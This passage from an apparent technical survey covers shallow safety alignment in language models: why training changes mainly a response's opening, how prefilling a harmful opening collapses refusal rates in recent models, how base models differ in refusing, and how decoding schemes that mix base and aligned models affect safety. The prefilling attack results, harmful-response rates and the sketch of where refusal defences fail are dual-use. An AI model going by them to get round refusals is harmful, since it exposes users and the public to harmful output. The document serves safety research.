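A third explanation applies even to the refusals that the model does see in training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that a base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, which leaves training little to teach after the opening. They call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency: a model that predicts each token from the ones before it tends to continue whatever is already there. In its strict form, it means that for any small number ε there is a position in the response after which

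P_base(next token | request, response so far) > 1 − ε

Standard supervised training raises the score of each token in an example, and the size of the gradient on that score is 1 minus the token's current probability. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.2 and a later token a probability of 0.98, the gradients are 0.8 and 0.02, so the first is 40 times as large. Even if an example refusal is 300 tokens long, the model would learn mostly from the first few.

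Lyu and colleagues also consider what happens to later tokens when training changes the weights for the sake of the opening, the effect that Young's calculation leaves out. A probability that is already close to 1 is hard to move. Apart from a small correction, one step of training changes the model's predictions at a later position by less than

η × C × √(2ε) × (size of the overall training signal)

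Here η is the size of the training step and C is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's scores. The researchers extend the result to many steps if each is small enough. The result covers supervised training and direct preference optimization, a common method of training on ranked pairs.

To test whether base models behave this way, researchers used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They measured the average probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the actual next token at each position in these responses. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. This fits the earlier finding that a base model usually continues a refusal that someone else has started.

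However, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.5, well below the near-certainty that the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is an idealisation, but argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be said in many ways. But with ε at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1, and the formula no longer implies that later changes must be small. The push on a token with a probability of 0.5 is also 0.5, which is weaker than at the start but far from negligible, especially when a refusal contains hundreds of such tokens. The measurements support the general tendency but don't show that it is strong enough to explain shallow alignment without the other causes.

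### Base-favored tokens

Bach and colleagues also think later positions receive too little training signal, but for more general reasons. Early tokens influence every prediction that follows, so the weights that produce them receive signals from many parts of the response. Later tokens depend on a long stretch of earlier text, which they believe dilutes the signal. If so, safety training would start to change the later positions but never finish.

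As a sign of unfinished training, they count what they call base-favored tokens. A token v is base-favored at a given position if

P_base(v) > P_aligned(v)

Bach and colleagues compared harmful requests, each followed by the start of a non-refusing response, with ordinary harmless requests. For the harmful requests, they found about 45 base-favored tokens at the first few positions and 35 after the fifteenth, compared with about 30 and 25 for the harmless ones. The most common base-favored tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, and none were obviously harmful words. The researchers conclude that safety training shifts the model's whole writing style, but incompletely.

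The counts are weak evidence for this. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the aligned model gives some tokens more probability than the base model does, it must give others less. Any two different models will therefore have base-favored tokens, however complete the training was. The counts are also highest at the start, where training changed the model most. Bach and colleagues attribute the early base-favored tokens to competition during training and the later ones to a lack of signal, but the counts are not enough to distinguish these causes. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the aligned version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

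In a more informative experiment, they adjusted token scores as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its response. If the base model gave a token a higher probability than the aligned model did, they lowered that token's score in proportion to the gap. With the first four tokens fixed in advance, this cut the share of harmful responses from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Because the adjustment only exaggerates existing differences between the two models, the aligned model must still have given safer continuations more probability than the base model did after the opening, but not enough to make them likely.

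### What separates the explanations

All of these accounts predict that training will change the opening most, but they differ on what would happen if the training examples changed. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, and its divergence from the base model then rose at later positions too. This should have been difficult if the training signal faded just because a token came late in the response. The result is consistent with the earlier training lacking suitable examples, or with its later tokens being too easy to predict. A refusal in the middle of an answer is both new to the model and unexpected, so the gradient from its first token is large even at the hundredth position.

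Similarly, Li, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained for reasoning kept differing from an ordinary base model at the start of new sentences throughout a long response. Training can evidently change a model's predictions for late tokens when those tokens matter to the result.

Qi and colleagues measured the training signal at each token position, but only while training an aligned model on harmful answers. The signal was by far the strongest at the first few tokens. These were also the tokens the model least expected, since it would normally have refused, so either their position or their unexpectedness could explain the result.

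The missing examples and the ease of continuing a refusal seem to be better supported causes than distance from the start, and they work together. Ordinary training contains no harmful answers that turn into refusals, and the model learns little from the refusals it does see after their opening. Distance may also contribute, but no experiment here isolates its effect.

### Newer models

Llama-2 and the first Gemma are old models, and developers have had time to respond. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested several later models while developing a method for restoring refusals midway through a response. They supplied the first part of a harmful answer, let each model continue without the new method, and checked the next 50 tokens for a stock refusal phrase.

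With no fixed text, the models refused almost all requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. After 25 fixed tokens, the refusal rate dropped below 10 per cent, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, refused less than 25 per cent of requests after 100 tokens, and its rate fell to between about zero and 15 per cent with longer fixed passages of up to 2,500 tokens. After 500 tokens, the aligned version of Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, refused at most 1.3 per cent of requests on each of four test sets.

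Searching for stock phrases misses refusals that are worded unusually or come after the fiftieth token. It also counts a harmless change of subject as a failure to refuse. These figures therefore show how rarely the models returned to a recognisable refusal, and the share of harmful responses could be lower than they suggest. Bach and colleagues measured the share of harmful responses instead, using longer fixed openings than in their four-token experiment.

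| Untreated aligned model | Year of release | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2023 | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2024 | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 2024 | 85.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2025 | 96.1% |

The newer models did much worse than Llama-2. Llama-2's rate of 23.0 per cent is well below the 42.1 to 57.0 per cent that Qi and colleagues found, so the result depends a good deal on which requests and fixed text the researchers choose. This makes comparisons within a study more reliable than comparisons between studies.

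Qwen-3-8B, which can reason before it answers, discussed whether the request was safe in 145 of its 384 responses, but 136 of those 145 were still harmful. According to Bach and colleagues, the discussion typically came after the harmful content.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models released between September 2023 and December 2025, using short passages that encouraged the model to comply. Adding these passages to the end of the user's request raised the share of harmful responses by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points. Placing them at the beginning of the model's response raised it by 34.6 to 41.4 points. The largest increase was in Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, where the share rose from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent. Since the passages were the same in both places, the difference must come mainly from their position. Recent safety training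 seems to have taught these models to resist encouragement from a user far better than encouragement that appears to be their own words.

All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the evidence from later in 2026 is thinner. *ShallowDefend*, from October, still describes current safety alignment as shallow, but it relies on the 2024 findings of Qi and colleagues. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) examines reasoning models with extra safety training. In two of them, STAR-1 and SafeChain, divergence from the base model was either low or fell steadily as the reasoning grew longer. The paper interprets both patterns as shallow alignment. A steady fall fits that description, but divergence that is low from the start could just mean that the training changed the model little at any point in the response.

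*ShallowDefend* (2026) examines a model trained to assess a request and write down a decision before it replies. The changes from training were spread across the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and faded after it. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. These results fit Young's argument that training changes a model most where the outcome is decided. In a model like this, the tokens that a base model must not write may come well after the opening.

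## What a base model does with a harmful request

When a router lets the base model write the opening of a response, the outcome depends largely on whether that model tends to begin with a refusal. Some base models refuse nearly every plainly harmful request, and others refuse fewer than one in five. Much of the difference seems to come from their training data, but the wording around the request and the method of counting refusals also affect the measured rates considerably.

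### Refusing without safety training

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of three models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it started with a common refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones, while the chat versions refused 90 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones. The base models therefore distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

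In this experiment the models always wrote their most probable token, so the rates may differ for methods that sample.

The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. As a model reads a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Comparing the averages for harmful and harmless requests gives what researchers call a refusal direction:

r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

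Adding r to a model's activations makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely. With r added, the base models refused more than 88 per cent of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. Adding r increased refusals even when it came from the chat version. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the chat version's r from the base model almost eliminated its refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two base models already had.

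LLaMA 1 was an exception. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly and briefly, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's own r often made it answer that it didn't understand or couldn't help, but removing r hardly changed how often it refused. Chat training may have created a largely new refusal mechanism in this model, although LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the other two families and sometimes just repeated the instruction.

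*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, from base model to aligned model, and found that r transferred less well. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21 per cent of harmful requests as a base model and 98 per cent in its Instruct version. Removing the Instruct version's own r cut its refusals to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's r from the Instruct version cut them only to 95 per cent. Tests on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, which were also used in the 2024 experiment, supported the same conclusion.

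The two sets of results are compatible. A base model may already respond to the signal that its chat version uses, even if it seldom produces that signal. In that case, the ability to refuse comes partly from pretraining, but alignment training does more than strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

### How much base models differ

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (KDD 2027), Peng, Deng and colleagues put 200 harmful requests directly to the base and aligned versions of three newer models.

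| Model family | Base model refuses | Aligned model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama | 47.5% | 96.0% |
| Ministral | 29.5% | 85.5% |

The aligned models' refusal rates are within 15 points of each other, but the base models' rates are 68 points apart. An aligned model's refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of its base model's.

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a similar gap while developing AlignBeam, a method in which an aligned model helps choose the opening. They tested each base model by itself. They searched each response for any of 22 refusal phrases, and they used the judge program that accompanies each test set to determine whether the response was harmless.

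| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal phrase | Llama-3.1-8B, judged harmless | Qwen3-8B-Base, refusal phrase | Qwen3-8B-Base, judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5% | 52.5% | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0% | 49.1% | 61.7% | 80.8% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1% | 53.2% | 37.1% | 64.5% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 34.9% | 39.5% | 55.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 30.0% | 11.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% |
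| WildJailbreak | 13.3% | 21.5% | 16.1% | 27.6% |

On AdvBench, whose requests are short and openly harmful, Qwen's base model refuses about five times as often as Llama's. The two models refuse at almost the same rate on WildJailbreak, where the harmful requests are disguised in longer text. Qwen's base model has evidently learned to refuse requests that look harmful, which protects it much less when the harm is hidden.

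The choice of base model could matter more than the number of tokens it writes. In the earlier example, the base model began a refusal with a probability of 0.2, and letting it write only the first token cut the refusal rate from 0.896 to 0.238. If the probability were 0.919, as Qwen's AdvBench figure might suggest, the rate would be

0.919 × 0.99 + 0.081 × 0.05 = 0.914

and no refusals would be lost overall. This treats a share of requests as if it were the probability for a single request, so it only illustrates the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the Llama model in the table, to show what a base model adds in variety.

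### Where the refusals come from

One proposed cause is that newer base models learned from ChatGPT's refusals, which people have posted online since its release in November 2022. This would explain why refusals from the base Gemma and Qwen models read like a chat model's, while LLaMA 1's don't. But it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1's web text dates from before ChatGPT. So does the training text of Pythia 12B, an openly documented model that refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in an informal test. People on the internet also decline to help, often because they don't know how.

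Text about AI can change how a base model expects an assistant to behave. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose, as an AI, between an acceptable and an unacceptable action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the unacceptable action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, and making about 1 per cent of the training data synthetic text about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9 per cent. The result makes the chatbot explanation more plausible, but the questions were about topics like deception and the pursuit of power and did not measure refusals.

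Developers also filter harmful material out of pretraining text, as Google did for Gemma 2. This might make a model more likely to continue a harmful request with a refusal, because it has seen fewer examples of people complying. Controlled experiments give this idea little support. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of text. They then gave all the models the same kind of instruction and safety training, followed by training on school mathematics, which tends to reduce refusals.

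| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest part | 43.8% |
| Safest part, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested base models directly and also found that, under ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of four. The safest were those that began with safe text and received the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining.

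In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) show one way filtering can fail. They trained small models on invented facts about drugs and their effects, then taught them to refuse questions about how to cause harm. Even when the pretraining text never named a drug as the answer to such a question, the models could infer the answer from ordinary statements about side effects. When the researchers supplied the start of a response, the models gave the harmful answer in 30.6 per cent of cases. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

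The third proposed cause is that developers mix instructions and model-written responses into the pretraining text. Qwen2's developers report adding both. This is a strong candidate because adding refusal dialogues lowered the success rate by 8.5 points in the experiments by Maini and colleagues, as shown in the table above. With the full set of safety measures, the base model's harmful completions fell from 44 to 11 per cent before any instruction tuning. If Qwen3's pretraining text also contains such examples, they could account for much of its base model's high refusal rate. This remains an inference because the full pretraining text is not public.

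Li and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each passage of pretraining text. After instruction training that also included such verdicts, their model recognised 91.2 per cent of unsafe responses, against 80.4 per cent for a model that saw them only in instruction training. A base model pretrained this way would bring some safety training to a combined system.

### Whether these are still base models

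Critics of the 2024 results objected that Qwen and Gemma are not true base models, because their pretraining data included instructions, responses and refusals, which already teach some of what alignment training does. One reply is that the models still learned only by predicting the next token, and that the dispute is about which text counts as ordinary. LLaMA 1 and Pythia are less open to this objection, and both refused some harmful requests, so the finding that pretraining can produce refusals still stands. But the objection weakens any claim that a refusal rate of 90 per cent or more comes from ordinary web text.

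For base-model drafting, how a model behaves matters more than whether it is labelled "base". A base model that already refuses harmful requests could be safer to draft with, but it would be a poor choice if its responses had also lost their variety. Some evidence suggests that a model can refuse without losing that variety. *The Alignment Tax* found that the base version of Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, still gave far more varied responses than the aligned version.

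### Refusals, broken text and judges

The two measures in the table for Llama and Qwen often differ. On the standard HarmBench requests, only 15.0 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses contain a refusal phrase, but the judge labels 49.1 per cent harmless. At least 34 per cent of the responses are therefore labelled harmless without containing a refusal phrase. Chawla and colleagues attribute the gap to incoherent or repetitive text, which contains nothing harmful but doesn't decline the request either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the opposite error, in which a judge labelled broken answers unsafe. Incoherent text can therefore raise or lower a base model's score, depending on how the judge labels it.

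When an aligned model continues a base model's response, it matters whether the base model refused or was just incoherent. An incoherent response gives no useful help by itself, but if the base model writes only the first few tokens, the aligned model may turn a confused beginning into a competent answer. If the base model begins with a refusal, the aligned model can continue refusing. The share of responses judged harmless therefore probably makes Llama's base model look safer than it is in a combined system.

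Phrase matching can count a harmful response as a refusal. Chawla and colleagues count a listed phrase anywhere in the response, and their list includes single words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which can easily appear in a response that complies. They also found responses that apologise and then give the harmful answer. On JailbreakBench, 30 per cent of Llama's responses contain a listed phrase, but the judge rated only 11 per cent harmless, so at least 19 of the 100 responses contain a phrase and were not rated harmless.

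The method can also miss real refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helped write the openings in AlignBeam, the judge rated 99.6 per cent of the AdvBench responses harmless, but only 7.1 per cent contained a listed phrase. The list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't", which may explain much of the difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, which did count "I can't", reports a refusal rate of 98 per cent for the same aligned model working alone.

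### How the prompt changes the result

An aligned model is trained with a fixed layout that marks where the user's request ends and the model's response begins. A base model may never have been trained on that layout, so researchers have to choose how to present the request. In the 2024 experiment, the base Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the chat version's layout. Before measuring refusals, the researchers changed the label for the responding speaker from "model" to "assistant" and added colons.

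A description of the speaker can have a larger effect. Pythia refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of its refusals were based on a claimed lack of understanding or ability. A base model predicts what the speaker in the text would say next, and a polite assistant would probably decline a harmful request.

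Some tests use prompts with no assistant in them. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the base model to complete, and this test produced their figures of 44 and 11 per cent. Nobody in these texts is asked for help, so a refusal would be an odd continuation. The test measures how readily a base model continues harmful writing, so it is more relevant when the model takes over partway through an answer. When the model writes the opening, rates from question-and-answer prompts are more relevant, provided that the combined system presents the request in a similar way.

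## Ways to let a base model write part of a response

A base model's own tendency to refuse matters most when the base model writes the opening of the response, and whether it does depends on the decoding method. Some methods switch between the base model and an aligned model word by word. Others switch after whole passages, blend the two models' probabilities, or have the aligned model check or rewrite the base model's text. In several methods, the aligned model writes at least the first word, but designers who explain this choice cite response quality rather than safety.

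### Nudging

In *Nudging*, the aligned model is 7 to 14 times smaller than the base model and adds a word wherever the base model is uncertain. The software repeats these steps, where the threshold γ is a number between 0 and 1:

1. The base model computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. If the highest of them is at least γ, the base model writes the token.
3. If it is below γ, the aligned model writes up to 16 tokens, and the software keeps only the first word.
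4. If the aligned model's 16 tokens reach the end of the response, the software keeps them all and stops.

γ was 0.3 or 0.4 on most tests. The software keeps a whole word because single tokens caused problems. On school mathematics, for example, the aligned Llama-2 usually began with "Sure", the base model completed this as "Surely", and the answer usually got worse.

The base model wrote about 90 per cent of the tokens in most tests. On a mixture of everyday and safety-related instructions, the aligned model wrote 5.5 per cent of the tokens in the Gemma-2 family and 17.9 per cent in the OLMo family. This small share greatly improved the base model's scores. Across 11 standard tests, the base version of Gemma-2-27B averaged 12.4 per cent on its own, and the two-billion-parameter aligned model averaged 55.7 per cent. Together they averaged 70.3 per cent, close to the large aligned model's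 74.4 per cent.

In the paper's main example, the aligned model opens the response with "Sure, I'd" because the base model is uncertain at that point. But the algorithm doesn't reserve the opening for the aligned model. If the base model gives some first token a probability of 0.8, it writes that token itself at the usual thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4.

Nudging was also not designed for variety. In all the experiments, each model wrote its most probable next token, so repeating a request would have produced the same response.

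### BACo

Wang and colleagues' method, Base-Aligned Model Collaboration or BACo, does aim at variety. Wang and colleagues write the combined model as

P_BACo(next token) = w × P_base(next token) + (1 − w) × P_aligned(next token)

Here w is always 0 or 1, so only one model's probabilities count at each step. The router sets w using one or more of four rules. Two use the base model's probabilities, and two use the kind of word that comes next.

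| Rule | The base model writes if |
|---|---|
| Probability | its highest next-token probability is below γ |
| Entropy | the entropy of its prediction is above γ |
| Punctuation | the aligned model's top token is not punctuation or formatting |
| Function words | the next word is not a function word, such as "and" or "if" |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability:

H = − the sum, over all tokens v, of P(v) × ln P(v)

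With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.693 when each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.325 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The threshold γ lets a user trade quality for variety. Raising γ makes the base model write more of the text under the probability rule and less under the entropy rule.

Nudging and BACo's probability rule use the same number in opposite ways.

| Base model's highest probability | Nudging | BACo's probability rule |
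|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Aligned model writes | Base model writes |
| Above the threshold | Base model writes | Aligned model writes |

Nudging treats the base model's uncertainty as a sign that it needs help, while BACo treats it as a sign that several continuations would be acceptable and lets the base model add variety there. Both interpretations are reasonable for ordinary requests. But the analysis in *Nudging* showed that the base model is uncertain at most of the positions that alignment training changed. BACo's probability rule therefore lets the base model write many of the tokens that Nudging would not.

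The best results came from combining the punctuation and probability rules. If the aligned model's top token is a punctuation mark or a line break, the aligned model writes. Otherwise, the router applies the probability rule. An appendix to the paper describes the combination differently. Under that description, the threshold would have almost no effect because the base model would write nearly every ordinary word, so the main text and the published algorithm are probably more reliable.

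The algorithm adds some fixed rules to the router:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. Whenever the latest token completes a word, the router chooses a model. Within a word, the same model continues.
3. The chosen model draws the next token.
4. If that token would end the response, but ending is not the aligned model's most probable choice, the same model draws again without that option.
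5. The process repeats until the response ends or reaches a length limit.

Together, the first two rules ensure that the aligned model writes the whole first word. This protects little of the opening, because the first word can be as short as "I" and the router can have the base model write what follows. With the best router, the base model's share of the text was highest near the start of the response and fell from there.

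Wang and colleagues have the aligned model write the first token because early tokens have a large influence, the two models disagree more on them, and a good start makes broken responses less likely. They say they took this rule from Nudging, although in Nudging's published algorithm the aligned model writes the first token only if the base model is uncertain.

The rule about endings lets the aligned model stop the base model from ending a response too soon, but it doesn't let the aligned model end the response while the base model is writing. Responses still broke off early more often when the router had the base model write more of the text.

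According to Wang and colleagues, the best router improved diversity and quality jointly by 21.3 per cent over the strongest competing method that needs no training. On NoveltyBench, human judges also found BACo's sets of responses more diverse than the aligned model's in 79.0 per cent of comparisons, and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83. Pairing two aligned models under the same router gave almost no benefit, so the gain depends on the base model.

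Much of the benefit seems to come from mixing the models at all, and less from the choice of router. Wang and colleagues plot diversity against quality for different thresholds and measure the area under the curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. On NoveltyBench, the best router scored 0.474, and a router that chose between the models at random scored 0.451. The two were practically equal for variety of wording (0.495 and 0.493), but the best router had a clearer lead for variety of meaning (0.452 against 0.409). There therefore seems to be some room to change the routing rules for safety without losing most of the variety.

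In a test on a single processor, BACo took 22.9 seconds per response, compared with 9.8 seconds for the aligned model alone, and needed about twice the memory.

### Switch Generation

Fixed rules can't take account of what a response needs next, so Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, trained a small language model, called the switcher, to help choose which model writes each part. Their method, Switch Generation, divides a response into segments of 50 tokens. Before each segment, the switcher reads the request and the text so far, with labels showing which model wrote each part. It then assigns a probability to each available model, and the software samples one of the likelier ones. In the main experiments, the available models were the base model Llama-3.1-8B, a version trained on example responses, and a fully aligned version.

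To create training examples for the switcher, the researchers began a response by choosing models at random and stopped somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent of the maximum length. Each model then wrote the next segment. From each of these three versions, they completed the response 32 times, again choosing models at random, and scored the results. The value of choosing model i at that point is the average score:

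s_i = (score of continuation 1 + … + score of continuation 32) / 32

The model with the highest average became the correct answer in that training example. The researchers made 10,000 examples for each of 18 tasks and trained one switcher per task and one for all the tasks together.

The averages are only a rough guide to the best choice, because they measure how well a segment works when later choices are random, whereas in use the switcher makes those choices too. The switcher also learns only what the score rewards, so it takes safety into account only if the score includes it. If a task is scored by the accuracy of the answers, making refusals less likely does not lower a segment's score.

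However, the switcher does not control the beginning of the response, because by default Feng and colleagues have the aligned model write the first and last segments. In Switch Generation, the aligned model therefore writes the entire opening in the first 50 tokens, whereas BACo guarantees it only one word. The base model can still take over at the 51st token, but by then the response has usually become either a refusal or an answer.

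The base model still added variety when it didn't write the opening. On a test of diversity in film reviews, the aligned model scored 0.93, the base model 13.76, and Switch Generation with a switcher trained for the task 17.39. Across all 18 tasks, Switch Generation did best on 13 and improved on the alternatives by 12.9 per cent on average. Those alternatives did not include BACo, so the results don't show which of the two methods produces more variety.

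### Averaging the two predictions

A system can also use both models for every token. In the simplest version, the software averages their probabilities and draws the next token from the result:

P_average(v) = ½ × P_base(v) + ½ × P_aligned(v)

Both models affect every token of the opening. If the aligned model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.20, the average is 0.575.

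Drawing from this average is equivalent to tossing a fair coin before each token to choose which model writes it. Averaging is therefore almost the same as BACo's random router set to one half, except that the router also follows BACo's rules about the first token, word boundaries and endings. But if the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one, a token with a probability of 0.575 is chosen every time, and the more confident model tends to determine the choice.

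Another version averages the scores that each model computes before converting them to probabilities. This makes the combined probability of a token proportional to the square root of P_base(v) × P_aligned(v). If there is only one alternative to the refusing token, the probability of refusal in the same example is

√(0.95 × 0.20) / [√(0.95 × 0.20) + √(0.05 × 0.80)] = 0.436 / 0.636 = 0.685

Averaging the two models' scores favours tokens that are reasonably likely under both, since a token stays unlikely if either model gives it a probability near zero. Averaging their probabilities instead can give a token a probability of up to one half even if one of the models would never write it.

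Averaging has mostly served as a baseline for other methods, and it has done poorly. *Nudging* tested a version that averaged only each model's five most probable tokens. It scored 48.0 per cent with Llama-2 models and 65.9 per cent with Gemma-2 models, while nudging scored 58.0 and 70.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues merged the predictions of their three models and solved 38.3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56.8 per cent for the aligned model alone. Merging did recover variety, raising the diversity score on film reviews to 10.75.

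### Drafting a text and rewriting it

A base model can also write a complete text that an aligned model then rewrites, instead of the two models sharing a response token by token. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to produce training data for other models, which is useful only if the examples are both good and different from one another.

The base model first reads three examples of the desired kind of text, such as school mathematics problems with solutions, and then writes a new one. The aligned model rewrites each draft separately, following an instruction to keep its idea but make it more realistic or correct. In one case, the base model gave a wrong answer to its own problem, and the aligned model clarified the question and corrected the reasoning.

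To test the method, Zhu and colleagues trained a small aligned Llama model on 1,000 generated mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on 500 real ones.

| Source of the generated problems | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 22.4% |
| Base model's drafts, rewritten by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| Base model's drafts, rewritten by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

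Problems from the base model were more useful than those from its aligned version, even though more of them contained mistakes, and rewriting improved them further. GPT-4o was also much more useful for rewriting the base model's problems than for inventing its own. The base model's advantage in variety did not extend to programming questions. It copied phrases from the three examples, and its questions were more alike than the aligned model's.

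In draft-then-rewrite, the aligned model writes every token that the user receives, including the opening. It gets the draft as part of a request, so it can still begin with a refusal. This may matter a great deal, because in the experiments by Li, Zhen and colleagues described earlier, passages that encouraged a model to comply had a much smaller effect in the user's request than at the start of the model's own response. But a harmful draft is not the same as encouragement, and Zhu and colleagues tested draft-then-rewrite on tasks such as mathematics, emails and programming, not on harmful requests.

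The method is less suitable for conversation. The user has to wait for two complete texts, and the base model needs examples of what to write. The aligned model may also remove some of the differences between drafts while improving them.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a second model can propose most of a response without changing what the first model would have written. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the technique to make large models faster. A large model often spends more time loading its weights from memory than calculating, so it can check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one.

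The proposing model is usually small, but the mathematics works for any model, including a base model. Let q(x) be the probability that the proposing model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the aligned model gives to it. Each round has five steps:

1. The proposing model drafts several tokens.
2. The aligned model computes its own probabilities at all these positions in a single pass.
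3. Starting from the left, the software accepts each draft token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and the rest of the draft, and draws a replacement from the distribution p′ below.
5. If it accepts the entire draft, it draws one more token from the aligned model.

The replacement comes from the part of the aligned model's distribution that the draft underrepresents:

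p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / the sum, over all tokens v, of max(0, p(v) − q(v))

Suppose, as before, that the aligned model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.20. Suppose also that the only other token begins an answer, and that the aligned model gives it 0.05 and the base model 0.80.

The base model drafts the refusing token 20 per cent of the time. Since p is greater than q for this token, the software always accepts it. The other 80 per cent of the time, the base model drafts the answering token, and the software accepts it with a probability of 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625. The answering token therefore gets through in 0.80 × 0.0625 = 0.05 of all cases, and the software rejects the draft in the remaining 0.75. The refusing token is the only one for which p is greater than q, so every replacement is a refusing token. The total probability of refusing is

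0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95

This is exactly the aligned model's own probability. Leviathan and colleagues prove that the same holds for every token and any pair of models. A token x can enter the response in two ways. The proposing model can draft it and the software accept it, which has the probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(q(x), p(x))

Or the software can reject a draft token and draw x as the replacement. The probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(q(v), p(v)) over all tokens v, which is also the sum by which the formula for p′ divides. The two cancel, so the probability of this second route is p(x) − min(q(x), p(x)). Adding the two routes gives

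min(q(x), p(x)) + p(x) − min(q(x), p(x)) = p(x)

At later positions, the aligned model computes p from the text that the software has kept, so the result holds for every token. Each complete response therefore has the same probability as if the aligned model had written all of it, and the refusal rate is the same too.

A poor draft makes the process slower but not less safe. In the example, the software accepts only a quarter of the draft tokens. It accepts most of them when the models agree more closely, and Leviathan and colleagues used this method to make an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast.

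The guarantee also rules out any gain in variety. If every response has exactly the probability the aligned model gives it, repeated requests will produce the aligned model's narrow range of responses, however varied the drafts were. A method that adds variety has to change the output distribution, and so loses this protection for refusals.

In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether the guarantee holds in real software, using a small Llama model trained to prefer harmful answers. The training reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93 to 2 per cent when it worked alone. When it drafted for a larger, unmodified Llama, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the original small model as the drafter. With either draft model, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 79 per cent, the same as when the larger model worked alone.

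The test used temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and accepts a draft token only if the aligned model would have chosen the same one. The test therefore checks more for programming errors than for the effects of chance. Small rounding differences still caused 9.3 per cent of outputs to differ from those of the aligned model alone. In 10 of 2,859 comparisons, the difference changed whether the response counted as safe.

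### Loosening the acceptance rule

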